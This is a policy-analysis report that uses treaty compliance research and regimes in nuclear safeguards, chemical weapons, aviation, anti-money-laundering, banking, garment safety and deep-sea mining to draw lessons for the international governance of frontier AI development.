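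A treaty can fail even when states comply with it. Members of the international whaling convention kept to its catch quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. A cap on AI training could fail in the same way if governments set it above the level at which training becomes dangerous.

### Shallow and deep agreements

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but dispute what the managerial school infers from it. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes. This doesn't show that rehearsal is useless, because the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

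Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A cap on AI training that no developer planned to exceed would be shallow.

Downs and colleagues then use a model to show that deeper agreements need stronger punishment. Two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement, and each punishes a violation by suspending the agreement. Larger tariff cuts benefit both countries more, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a violation leads to a suspension of two periods. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a discount factor of 0.95 per period. The general result requires only that the temptation to cheat grow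 faster than the benefits, and it holds whether a central body or the other states carry out the punishment.

Some major international agreements seem to have required little change from the states that joined them. SALT I, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, roughly froze the number of missile launchers that each already had or was building. SALT II reduced launchers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, appears to require much more. But Downs and colleagues cite research by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make.

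START, a later arms treaty, is one of the cases that fit the theory of Downs and colleagues poorly. It cut the superpowers' nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent but had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues count it among the deep agreements but doubt that it was as deep as it looked, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons no longer existed. They may be right, but the theory becomes difficult to refute if a deep agreement can be reclassified as shallow after it succeeds. Chayes and Chayes add that a loose first agreement may lead governments to take a problem more seriously later, so shallowness at the start is not always a failure.

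Some governments deliberately cheated on treaties that demanded real sacrifices. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships between the world wars. It allowed the United States to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two of them displaced nearly 36,000. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Vague wording and lack of skill don't explain these breaches. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

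Both schools cite Ronald Mitchell's research on oil tankers. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but for more than two decades ships discharged several times the limit. From 1978, new rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast, the water that keeps an empty ship stable, so that it would no longer mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. Keohane and Martin present this as proof that rules can change behaviour. Downs and colleagues stress that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two readings are compatible, because an inspector can see a tank in port far more easily than a discharge in the open ocean, so the new rule made breaches visible and allowed ports to punish them.

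### Testing the selection effect

Rules can appear to constrain the states that join them when those states meant to follow the rules anyway. This is called a selection effect. In an invented example, 50 of 100 countries like open markets and restrict foreign payments in 20 per cent of years. The other 50 distrust open markets and restrict payments in 80 per cent of years. A treaty against restrictions changes nobody's behaviour, but 40 of the first group sign it and only 10 of the second. Signatories then restrict payments in 32 per cent of years and everyone else in 68 per cent. The 36-point gap comes entirely from which countries chose to sign.

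Political scientists debated this question in the case of Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and oversees the international payments system. A government that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current transactions. If an importer owes a foreign supplier, for example, the authorities must make the foreign currency available. Governments accept the obligation voluntarily and cannot withdraw from it.

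The IMF has rarely punished governments that break their public legal promise not to restrict payments. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argues that governments keep the promise because investors and traders lose trust in those that break it. She estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than comparable countries that had not signed.

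von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, and countries that had not signed did so in 76 per cent. But much of the change came before anyone signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 per cent in the last few years beforehand. The IMF itself encouraged this order of events by urging members to lift their restrictions first and sign afterwards.

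Some causes of signing do not appear in any data set, such as a government's private conviction that open markets are good policy. To account for them, von Stein built a statistical model with linked equations for the decision to sign and the decision to restrict payments that let hidden causes influence both. She found that signatories' hidden reasons for signing also made them less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment had little constraining power of its own.

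Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Only a government that expects to comply will accept the political burden of joining, but if a later crisis tempts it to break its promise, having made the promise gives it a reason not to. They also suggested that governments may lift restrictions early because they plan to sign, in which case some of the change before signing is an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this argument. She replied that governments worried about their reputation would be unlikely to relax their compliance after signing, yet restrictions were more common in later years than in the year of signature.

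Simmons and Hopkins also raised technical objections to von Stein's model. They argued that it relied on strong assumptions about causes that nobody can observe, and that it included a variable that predicted signing almost perfectly, so its estimates would not settle on the right answer even with unlimited data. When they removed only the correction for hidden selection, the estimate barely changed. Most of the difference between the two sides' estimates came from how each had treated the time since a country last had restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins then used matching, which compares signatories with non-signatories that resemble them on measured characteristics.

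| Estimate for the second year after a country's last restrictions | Method | Fall in the chance of new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Regression with controls for measured differences | 27 points |
| von Stein, as Simmons and Hopkins report it | Model that corrects for hidden selection | 13 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins | von Stein's model without that correction | 16 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching | Close to 27 points |

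Matching cannot remove hidden differences, so it does not settle the question that von Stein raised. Her own estimate is also very uncertain. Simmons and Hopkins reproduced it and found a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 points in the wrong direction to 29 points in the right one, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as Simmons's. In the first year, the estimated effect was about 10 points and the interval excluded zero. After the second year, the estimated effect was about 1 point with the correction and 2 without it.

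Article VIII therefore probably did restrain some governments, mainly those that had recently lifted restrictions and might have brought them back. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, who also used matching, later found that the effect of signing was conditional, with countries becoming more or less likely to keep such commitments when their executive shifted to the left or right. A treaty can thus bind the government that signed it more reliably than its successor.

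The same problem affects any estimate of the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that never wanted a bomb gives up nothing by joining, so its compliance is not evidence that the treaty restrained it.

### Conditions for real constraint

Compliance with Article VIII is easier to sustain than restraint in an AI race, because a country that keeps its payments open earns investors' trust even if its neighbours restrict theirs, whereas a country that slows its AI developers may fall behind. Simmons also found that governments were more likely to comply when others in their region did. When many countries break a rule together, investors learn less from each breach and cannot easily punish everyone. Reputation therefore restrains governments least once many have begun breaking the rules, which is when rivals in a race would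 need that restraint most.

Governments, like rival developers, may need only assurance that the others will comply, and the managerial school's advice fits that case. If each would gain by cheating even when the others comply, the advice of Downs and colleagues fits better, and penalties have to rise with the depth of the agreement. A treaty could move from the first situation to the second as the commercial or military value of AI grows.

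Monitoring helps in both situations. The IMF published data on members' restrictions, so investors could judge compliance. Dai points out that treaties differ greatly in how they gather such information, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's organisation conducts routine and special inspections. But detecting violations of the naval treaty did not stop them, because no government was willing to act.

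In international trade, penalties grew along with obligations. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country accused of a breach could veto the ruling against it, and members used the formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the WTO, which removed that veto and made permission to retaliate almost automatic. Downs and colleagues think that governments would not have accepted such deep commitments without stronger enforcement.

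American power played a part in creating the WTO's stronger procedures. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT, and some trade scholars credit this pressure with persuading other countries to accept the new procedures. This is partly what Mearsheimer would predict, since the strongest state got a system it wanted. A powerful state can also wreck an agreement. The United States helped to launch the UN negotiations on the law of the sea, but after more than ten years of talks a new American administration found the result unacceptable.

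Leaders may also keep penalties low on purpose. Downs and colleagues argue that politicians expect that breaking a trade rule will sometimes gain them more support than it loses. They choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still break a rule on those occasions. A government that expected to need a sudden advance in military AI would have the same reason to prefer a weak penalty.

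Downs and colleagues acknowledge that new technology, changing prices, new ideas and domestic political change have together done more for cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement. But governments cannot easily produce such changes, while they can write a penalty into a treaty.

States can also choose their partners. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of states that rarely need to break the rules may be able to set and enforce deeper ones, and that this may be why large organisations tend towards shallow cooperation. A body for frontier AI could cover most frontier developers without including most of the world's countries, but it would have to include the United States and China, the two governments best able to resist a penalty.

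## How have international rules reached private firms in other industries?

Most companies that follow an international rule never signed it but had it applied to them by someone with power over them, such as a government, a foreign regulator, a bank or a customer. The International Seabed Authority is one of the few intergovernmental bodies that deal with firms directly, through contracts with deep-sea mining companies. Nuclear power, chemicals, aviation, banking and clothing all have long enough records to judge how well the indirect methods work.

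### Inspecting private plants through the state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, a set of accounting checks and inspections meant to show that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state must run a national accounting system. A company that owns a plant records its nuclear material and reports to the national authority, which reports to the IAEA, and IAEA inspectors compare the reports with what they measure on site. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 900 and ships 880, its books should show 120. If inspectors measure 112, they have to find out whether the other 8 were lost as waste, mismeasured or diverted to a secret programme.

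Private ownership does not prevent international inspection. Urenco enriches uranium in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Two German energy companies own a third of it, and the British and Dutch governments own the rest. The design of its centrifuges is a trade secret and would also help anyone trying to build a bomb, so Urenco had good reasons to keep outsiders away from them. In the early 1980s the governments with centrifuge plants agreed on a compromise with the nuclear inspectorates. Inspectors mostly check what enters and leaves a plant, but they may also enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year.

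In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verifications in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of more than two each. The total was about the same in 2018, at 3,011, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Equipment monitors sites between visits. The agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect missing material.

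The IAEA cannot fine an operator. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, but only the state can punish the operator. If the state blocks access, the inspectors cannot proceed. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board in June 2026 that Iran was preventing field verification everywhere except the Bushehr power plant (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The agency could therefore draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

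The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer comparison for AI because it inspects ordinary commercial plants. It carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. Member states must pass laws that apply to their companies. In Britain, anyone who works with certain toxic chemicals must by law supply information and admit inspectors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) says officials deal with about 350 organisations a year. Britain received five inspections in 2025, three of them at industrial sites, and none left an unresolved issue.

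The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. OPCW (2025) gives the following figures for 2024.

| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (includes nerve and blister agents) | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 (fewer industrial uses) | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 (often made in bulk for industry) | 374 | 10 | 3% |
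| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

At that rate, inspectors would visit an ordinary plant about once every 32 years. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 but only about 80 a year during the pandemic. It does not plan to return to 241 until 2027. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) warned that late payments by major contributors might force it to cut inspections. It still reached its target of 200 that year, but OPCW (2026) said that travel costs and poor security might keep it from completing the 210 planned for 2026.

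The inspections also reveal many problems with paperwork. In 2024 inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the term for a real doubt about compliance, but 11 of the 200 visits raised issues that needed further attention and 108 ended with a request for more information in the declarations. Problems were more common in trade records, with discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers between member states that were large enough to declare. Inspectors took and analysed samples on six visits.

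Commercial secrecy limits what inspectors can see. Under the US *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, 1998), an owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant. A judge must issue it promptly if the government shows that the site qualifies and, for ordinary plants, that the visit will not take the national total above 20 for the year. Inspectors may not look at research, pricing or patent data unless the Convention requires it, and no sample may go to a laboratory abroad. The president may refuse any inspection on grounds of national security. Under these terms, an AI inspectorate could perhaps count a developer's chips, but it would have trouble seeing the experiments, which are research data.

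American chemical companies supported the treaty anyway, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. Their trade association told senators in 1997 that failing to ratify it could cost up to $600 million a year in exports. China, which has an enormous chemical industry, has also accepted foreign inspectors. The 500th industry inspection there took place in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

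It is much harder to say whether the inspections constrain anybody. Few chemical companies wanted to make nerve gas, so a clean record mostly reflects their lack of interest. The visits reassure governments about each other's industries, which is useful but easier than stopping a company from doing something profitable. Even so, AI proposals often borrow from both inspectorates. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) does so in its plan to limit computing power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and noted a common objection to the analogy, that non-state actors do much of the work in AI. The chemical inspections weaken that objection, since private plants in dozens of countries already admit international inspectors.

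### Grading the country instead of the firm

Airlines need permission to fly into other countries, but no government could thoroughly inspect every foreign airline. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each government certifies its own airlines, and other governments accept the certificates as long as they meet minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets those standards and since 1999 has audited whether governments can apply them. Its auditors look at a country's aviation laws, its inspectors and how it licenses airlines, and the country's score is the share of audit questions with a satisfactory answer. In the early 2020s the world average was a little under 70 per cent.

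ICAO publishes its audit results but cannot ground an airline, so any penalty comes from other governments. In 2015 it found a significant safety concern in Thailand. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and that December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai carriers from opening American routes. Thailand created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines' certificates. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until April 2025. Airlines that had done nothing wrong faced restrictions because of their regulator's weakness, which gave them a reason to lobby for a better one.

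Auditing national regulators works only if the auditors can judge the best regulators as well as the weak ones. American regulators scored well in audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization, yet they certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An audit of a country's laws and staffing can miss a failure like that. Regulators of frontier AI would depend on developers' expertise at least as heavily as American regulators depended on Boeing's.

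The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, uses the same approach with a harsher penalty. It writes recommendations for governments, such as requiring banks to find out who really owns an account. Evaluators from other member governments and the FATF's staff then assess each country. A country with serious weaknesses that promises to fix them goes on the "grey list". The worst cases go on the "black list", and the FATF asks its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on the black list in October 2022.

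The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does not issue fines, but it lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Foreign banks respond by asking more questions, delaying payments or dropping customers. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Some of this very large effect may come from the problems that got countries listed.

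Listed governments do change their laws. Between 2000 and 2006 an earlier version of the list named 23 countries and territories, and the FATF eventually removed every one after reforms. Changing the behaviour of the banks and company agents those laws govern has been harder. In a 2022 review the FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. But 97 per cent of the 120 countries assessed in that review were rated low or moderate for how effectively they prevented money laundering in the private sector.

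International rules require firms that set up companies for clients to identify their customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested compliance in *Global Shell Games* (2012). They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to these firms in 182 countries, asking for a company with an untraceable owner. Of the replies, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 per cent that asked for none. Firms in tax havens, which had been through years of FATF pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich OECD countries. The threat of listing therefore seemed to reach some firms, but mostly in places that foreign banks could easily avoid.

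### Common standards that home supervisors apply

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees banking standards that its members promise to write into their own law. The standards have no legal force, and each bank answers to its national supervisor, with no international inspectorate or blacklist. The first accord, in 1988, required international banks to fund at least 8 per cent of their assets with capital, after adjusting each asset for its risk. Capital is money that can absorb losses before depositors suffer. A loan of 100 to a company needed 8 of capital, a mortgage of 100 needed 4, and a loan to the government of a rich country needed none.

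The main financial powers agreed on a bank capital standard only partly for safety reasons. Debt defaults in Latin America had exposed how little capital large American banks held, and Congress wanted them to hold more. The banks complained that Japanese rivals with thinner capital would take their business. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint standard, and foreign banks could see that they might have to meet it to operate in New York and London. Japan joined after winning a concession that let its banks count as capital part of the unrealised gains on shares they held. Oatley and Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted above all to shift some of the cost of regulation onto foreign banks.

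Banks did raise more capital. The Basel Committee's 1999 study, *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, found that the average capital ratio at major banks in the main industrial countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. The study could not establish how much of the increase was due to the accord, because investors were also demanding safer banks. It also found that banks were becoming better at getting around the rules.

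Banks got around international capital rules partly by turning loans into arrangements that required less capital. A promise to lend money for less than a year required none, so banks wrote promises that lasted 364 days. Others set up legally separate companies that bought loans with short-term borrowing, and guaranteed the lenders against loss. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without Risk Transfer*, found that banks had moved assets worth $1.3 trillion into these companies before the financial crisis. When the borrowing dried up in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses, because they had complied with the rules while keeping most of the risk.

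Risk also moved to firms and countries with weaker rules. European banks bought protection against loan losses from the American insurance group AIG, which did not have to hold capital as a bank would. At the end of 2007, about $379 billion of the protection AIG had sold served mainly to reduce its customers' required capital. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) examines British banks whose supervisor raised their capital requirements. Those banks lent less, but branches of foreign banks, which answered to supervisors elsewhere, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction.

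Later versions of the accord let large banks estimate risk with their own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 banking groups to assess the same hypothetical loans. A bank with a true capital ratio of 10 per cent could have reported a ratio from about 8 to 12 per cent, though most banks were within one point of the true figure. The Committee has since set a minimum for the models' risk estimates. It also reviews whether members' laws match the accord. In December 2014 it judged the European Union "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, and the EU faced no penalty.

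A limit on AI training would be open to the same evasion. If the cap were 10²⁷ operations and regulators counted only the first stage of training, a developer could use more computation in the later stages, or let a company abroad train the model and then buy it. In both cases the developer would comply with the rule and the danger would be about the same.

### Binding firms by contract

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had visited factories in the building before the disaster. Within weeks, global trade unions and clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract to which no government was a party. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

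The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh bound the clothing brands that signed it, although the dangerous buildings belonged to their suppliers. Brands had to make their suppliers accept inspections and repairs, help make the repairs affordable, and stop buying from any factory that refused. Engineers working for the Accord inspected the factories and published reports on each one. Unions and companies had equal votes on the steering committee, which had a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. If a brand broke its promise, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's own country could enforce the award.

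Unions used that power twice in 2016, when they began cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague claiming that brands had not made suppliers repair factories on time. Both cases settled, the second in January 2018 for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. The Accord published its list of signatories, but the names of the two brands in the cases stayed confidential, which must have weakened the cases' effect on other brands.

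The Accord's first inspections covered about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, including locked exits and overloaded floors. Factories had fixed around 85 per cent of these by 2018 and later more than 90 per cent. Well over a hundred factories lost their Accord customers because they would not make repairs. The work ran years behind the original plans, which gave most factories months, but it fixed real hazards.

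It is less certain how much of this came from the contract. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused to join, largely because they feared legal liability, and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its promises were weaker and gave unions no comparable right to sue, yet it reported 93 per cent of repairs complete at the end of 2018. Both groups had inspectors, public attention and the power to stop buying, which may have mattered more than arbitration. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) gives better evidence that buyers can change behaviour. In a randomised trial with 84 factories that supplied Alliance members, pressure from the buyers raised compliance with a Bangladeshi law on worker safety committees, although the effects on safety itself were small.

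The Accord also needed the government's permission to operate. Factory owners and officials objected to a foreign inspectorate, and after a long court case, the Accord's local office handed over to a new council in 2020. Factory owners have a share of the council's votes. The brands signed a successor, the International Accord, in 2021 and extended the model to Pakistan in 2023.

### Do these regimes need the largest markets?

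Drezner (2007), in *All Politics Is Global*, argues that international regulation works when and only when the governments with the largest markets agree on it. Their firms can do without smaller markets, but everyone else needs access to theirs. When he wrote, the largest markets were the United States and the European Union. If these two powers disagree only with each other, he expects rival standards. If they also disagree sharply with other states, he expects "sham standards" that governments sign and nobody enforces.

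Most of the cases fit his claim that agreement among the largest markets is necessary. The G7 created the FATF, and the joint American and British standard of 1987 made the Basel accord possible. ICAO's audits hurt a country when American, European or other large regulators act on them. But regimes that the largest markets opposed rarely last long enough for anyone to study, so the surviving regimes were always likely to fit the claim.

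The Bangladesh Accord fits Drezner's account less well. He treats labour standards as a typical sham, and no group of governments agreed to enforce building safety in Bangladesh. The largest American retailers also stayed out of the Accord. But more than half of the country's clothing exports went to Europe, so European brands together had enough buying power to threaten a supplier. Market size mattered, but private buyers could use it without a treaty. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent, because a developer's customers are mostly scattered and few have asked it to slow down.

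Agreement among the largest markets is also not enough. They agreed on the Basel banking rules and the FATF's standards, but under Basel the risk moved elsewhere, and most countries passed the FATF's laws without making them work. Rules changed what firms did where inspectors could see and count what mattered, such as kilograms of uranium or fire exits, and where the firm or its country needed something that others could withhold. Inspectors could not see and count bank risk in that way, and the danger of an AI model may be more like bank risk than like uranium.

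Drezner's argument also matters for AI because the penalty in most of these regimes is loss of access to a larger market, which threatens Thailand much more than the United States. The largest powers have treated their own obligations more loosely. For example, the American president can turn away chemical inspectors, and the EU failed a review under Basel. Frontier developers are mostly in the United States and China, which have the two largest national economies, so these cases offer the least evidence about the governments that matter most for AI safety.

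The 1988 banking accord is the best counterexample, because American banks had to raise capital too. But Congress already wanted them to, and the rule looked likely to cost Japanese banks more. The United States might likewise accept a limit on AI development if Congress already wanted one and it looked likely to burden Chinese developers more. China would then have the same reason to object as Japan did, and its developers depend less on American customers than Japanese banks depended on access to New York and London.

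## What happens when a firm's home government opposes the international body?

A government can stay out of an international body and still decide how much power the body has over the country's companies, because they answer to the country's laws. In deep-sea mining, for example, the United States recently opened its own licensing route to a company already under contract to an international regulator. It also recently asked AI developers to stop giving unreleased models to Britain's official testers, and reportedly dropped the request about two weeks later.

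### What the Seabed Authority can require of a company

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters are the "common heritage of mankind". Countries and companies may mine them only under the rules of the International Seabed Authority. Every country that joins the Convention also joins the Authority, which had 172 member states by July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The United States has never joined.

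To explore the international seabed, a company must find a member state to sponsor it and then sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The contract gives it the exclusive right to explore one area for 15 years. In return, the company accepts the Authority's control, reports every year, and answers any reasonable further questions from the Secretary-General. The Authority may also inspect every installation the company uses on the international seabed, as it explained in a court filing (International Seabed Authority, 2026). No AI body has comparable powers over a developer.

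However, the Authority's contractors can explore but not yet mine, because its members have not finished the necessary rules. They have worked on the rules since 2014 and regularly missed their own deadlines, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

### The Metals Company turns to Washington

The Metals Company is a Canadian firm that wants to collect nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, from the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. Two of its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which signed its contract on 22 July 2011, and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML).

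In March 2025, just before the last day of a meeting of the Authority's governing Council, the company announced that a third subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply to mine under an American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. The act allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to mine in international waters. The US government regards such mining as a freedom of the high seas. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, called any unilateral mining a violation of international law.

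On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up deep-sea mining licences and reduce American dependence on foreign minerals. TMC USA applied that month for permission to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of seabed.

The company also secured a promise from its sponsor, Nauru, not to dispute, oppose or obstruct its applications to the United States, except to defend Nauru's own rights or reputation. The promise was part of a new sponsorship agreement that Nauru and NORI announced on 4 June 2025, and the Authority quoted the clause in its court filing. Tonga was negotiating something similar. The Convention relies on sponsoring states to keep their companies within the rules, and Nauru also had a seat on the Council that would have to judge the matter.

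On 21 January 2026 NOAA shortened its procedure by letting qualified companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. Since 1980 a company had needed the licence before it could apply for the permit. NOAA's *Small Business Compliance Guide* (2026) presents the change as a simpler process with no new obligations. TMC USA filed the first combined application and increased the area it sought to about 65,000 square kilometres, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

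On 28 April 2026 NOAA found the application "fully compliant" with the Act's information requirements, meaning that NOAA could process it but had not approved it. NOAA published the official notice of the application, *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), on 19 August and opened 60 days of public comment. NOAA had planned to decide by the end of October whether to certify the application, but in November the company said that the decision would come by mid-December (PJ Media, *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track*, 2026). After certification, NOAA could issue a permit only after an environmental review and more public comment.

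NOAA had already certified a separate, exploration-only application in May 2026, covering about 122,000 square kilometres. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that NOAA withheld studies and other documents that the Act requires it to make public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

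The company has spent more than a year and a half on the American route without getting permission to mine. Washington could free it from the Authority's control fairly easily, but NOAA still has to follow the notice and review procedures in the 1980 Act, and American courts can enforce them.

### How the Authority responded

The Authority already knew about the possible breach because the company had announced its plan publicly. On 21 July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into contractors at risk of breaking their contracts. In January 2026 Carvalho asked all 21 contractors to report anything that might put them at such risk. None did, including NORI and TOML, although TMC USA had openly applied to NOAA for an area that overlapped with their contract areas. NORI and TOML also called Carvalho's request unlawful.

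On 16 March the Authority asked NORI and TOML whether they had done or planned anything that might help someone to appropriate seabed resources outside the Convention, whether they had acted inconsistently with their own exclusive rights, and whether they had shared exploration data with outsiders. The last question was probably the most awkward, because TMC USA built its application on more than a decade of research by the company and its partners, and Greenpeace argued that only NORI and TOML had been entitled to explore that area. Answers were due by 31 May, but the Authority had received no substantive answer by 25 June.

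Instead, the two companies asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, to suspend the inquiry. No one had previously brought a contentious case against the Authority under this part of the Convention. The companies objected mainly to the procedure, and the Authority replied that they were trying to dictate how it should do its job.

On 18 July 2026 the Chamber issued orders that gave each side part of what it wanted. In NORI's case, the judges let the inquiry continue but unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). They also said they would not rule on how the Authority uses its discretion. The orders did not settle whether an American application breaks a contract with the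 Authority. Hong (2026) concludes in *Before Exploitation Begins* that the orders preserve the Authority's supervisory role.

NORI's contract was due to expire four days later, so the Authority had a chance to impose a real penalty. Its expert commission must recommend an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control. On 10 July the commission had concluded that NORI met this test (International Seabed Authority's *Application for extension of the contract for exploration for polymetallic nodules* (2026)). The Council agreed and extended the contract for five years.

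Greenpeace saw the extension as a sign that companies could go outside the system without consequences. The Council had reasonable grounds for granting it, because the Authority had promised the Chamber to treat the extension fairly and separately from the inquiry. A refusal before the inquiry had found anything would have been hard to defend in court. The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) records that the extensions do not limit any later action against contractors. Still, the company now holds its international contract until 2031 while it seeks an American permit for part of the same seabed.

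The inquiry has also become very slow. The commission has until the end of the first part of the Authority's 2027 session to clarify its questions, and the companies have until the end of the second part to answer. Sessions usually finish in July, so the answers may come two years after the Council ordered the inquiry. In spring 2026 The Metals Company expected the whole American process to end by March 2027, according to MarineLink's *TMC Seabed Mining Application Meets US Federal Requirements*. That looks optimistic after NOAA's delay, but the permit could still arrive before the companies' answers.

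The Authority's members have not agreed on anything stronger. In July 2026 the Assembly considered asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion, partly on whether members must refuse to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the system. Russia supported the request, and China supported it in principle, but many members wanted to refine the questions or doubted the timing. The Assembly postponed the matter to 2027.

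The Authority may have most influence through the question of whether governments recognise The Metals Company's title to the metal it mines. The company has asked to keep its contract and has gone to court partly to protect it, which suggests that the American route does not give it everything it needs. It has considered processing its nodules in existing plants overseas, and a plant in a member state might face legal trouble if that government refused to recognise the title. But governments would have to act against a company that the United States supports, and so far they have not agreed even to ask the judges about recognition.

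The Authority may deserve much of the blame for the company's move. NORI and the other contractors that sought extensions all cited the missing mining rules, and many contractors have slowed their exploration for the same reason. The company had held a contract since 2011 but could not use it to mine, so it had a commercial reason to look elsewhere. But the other contractors faced the same delay, and most waited. The Metals Company had an alternative because the United States was outside the Convention and had kept its own seabed mining law.

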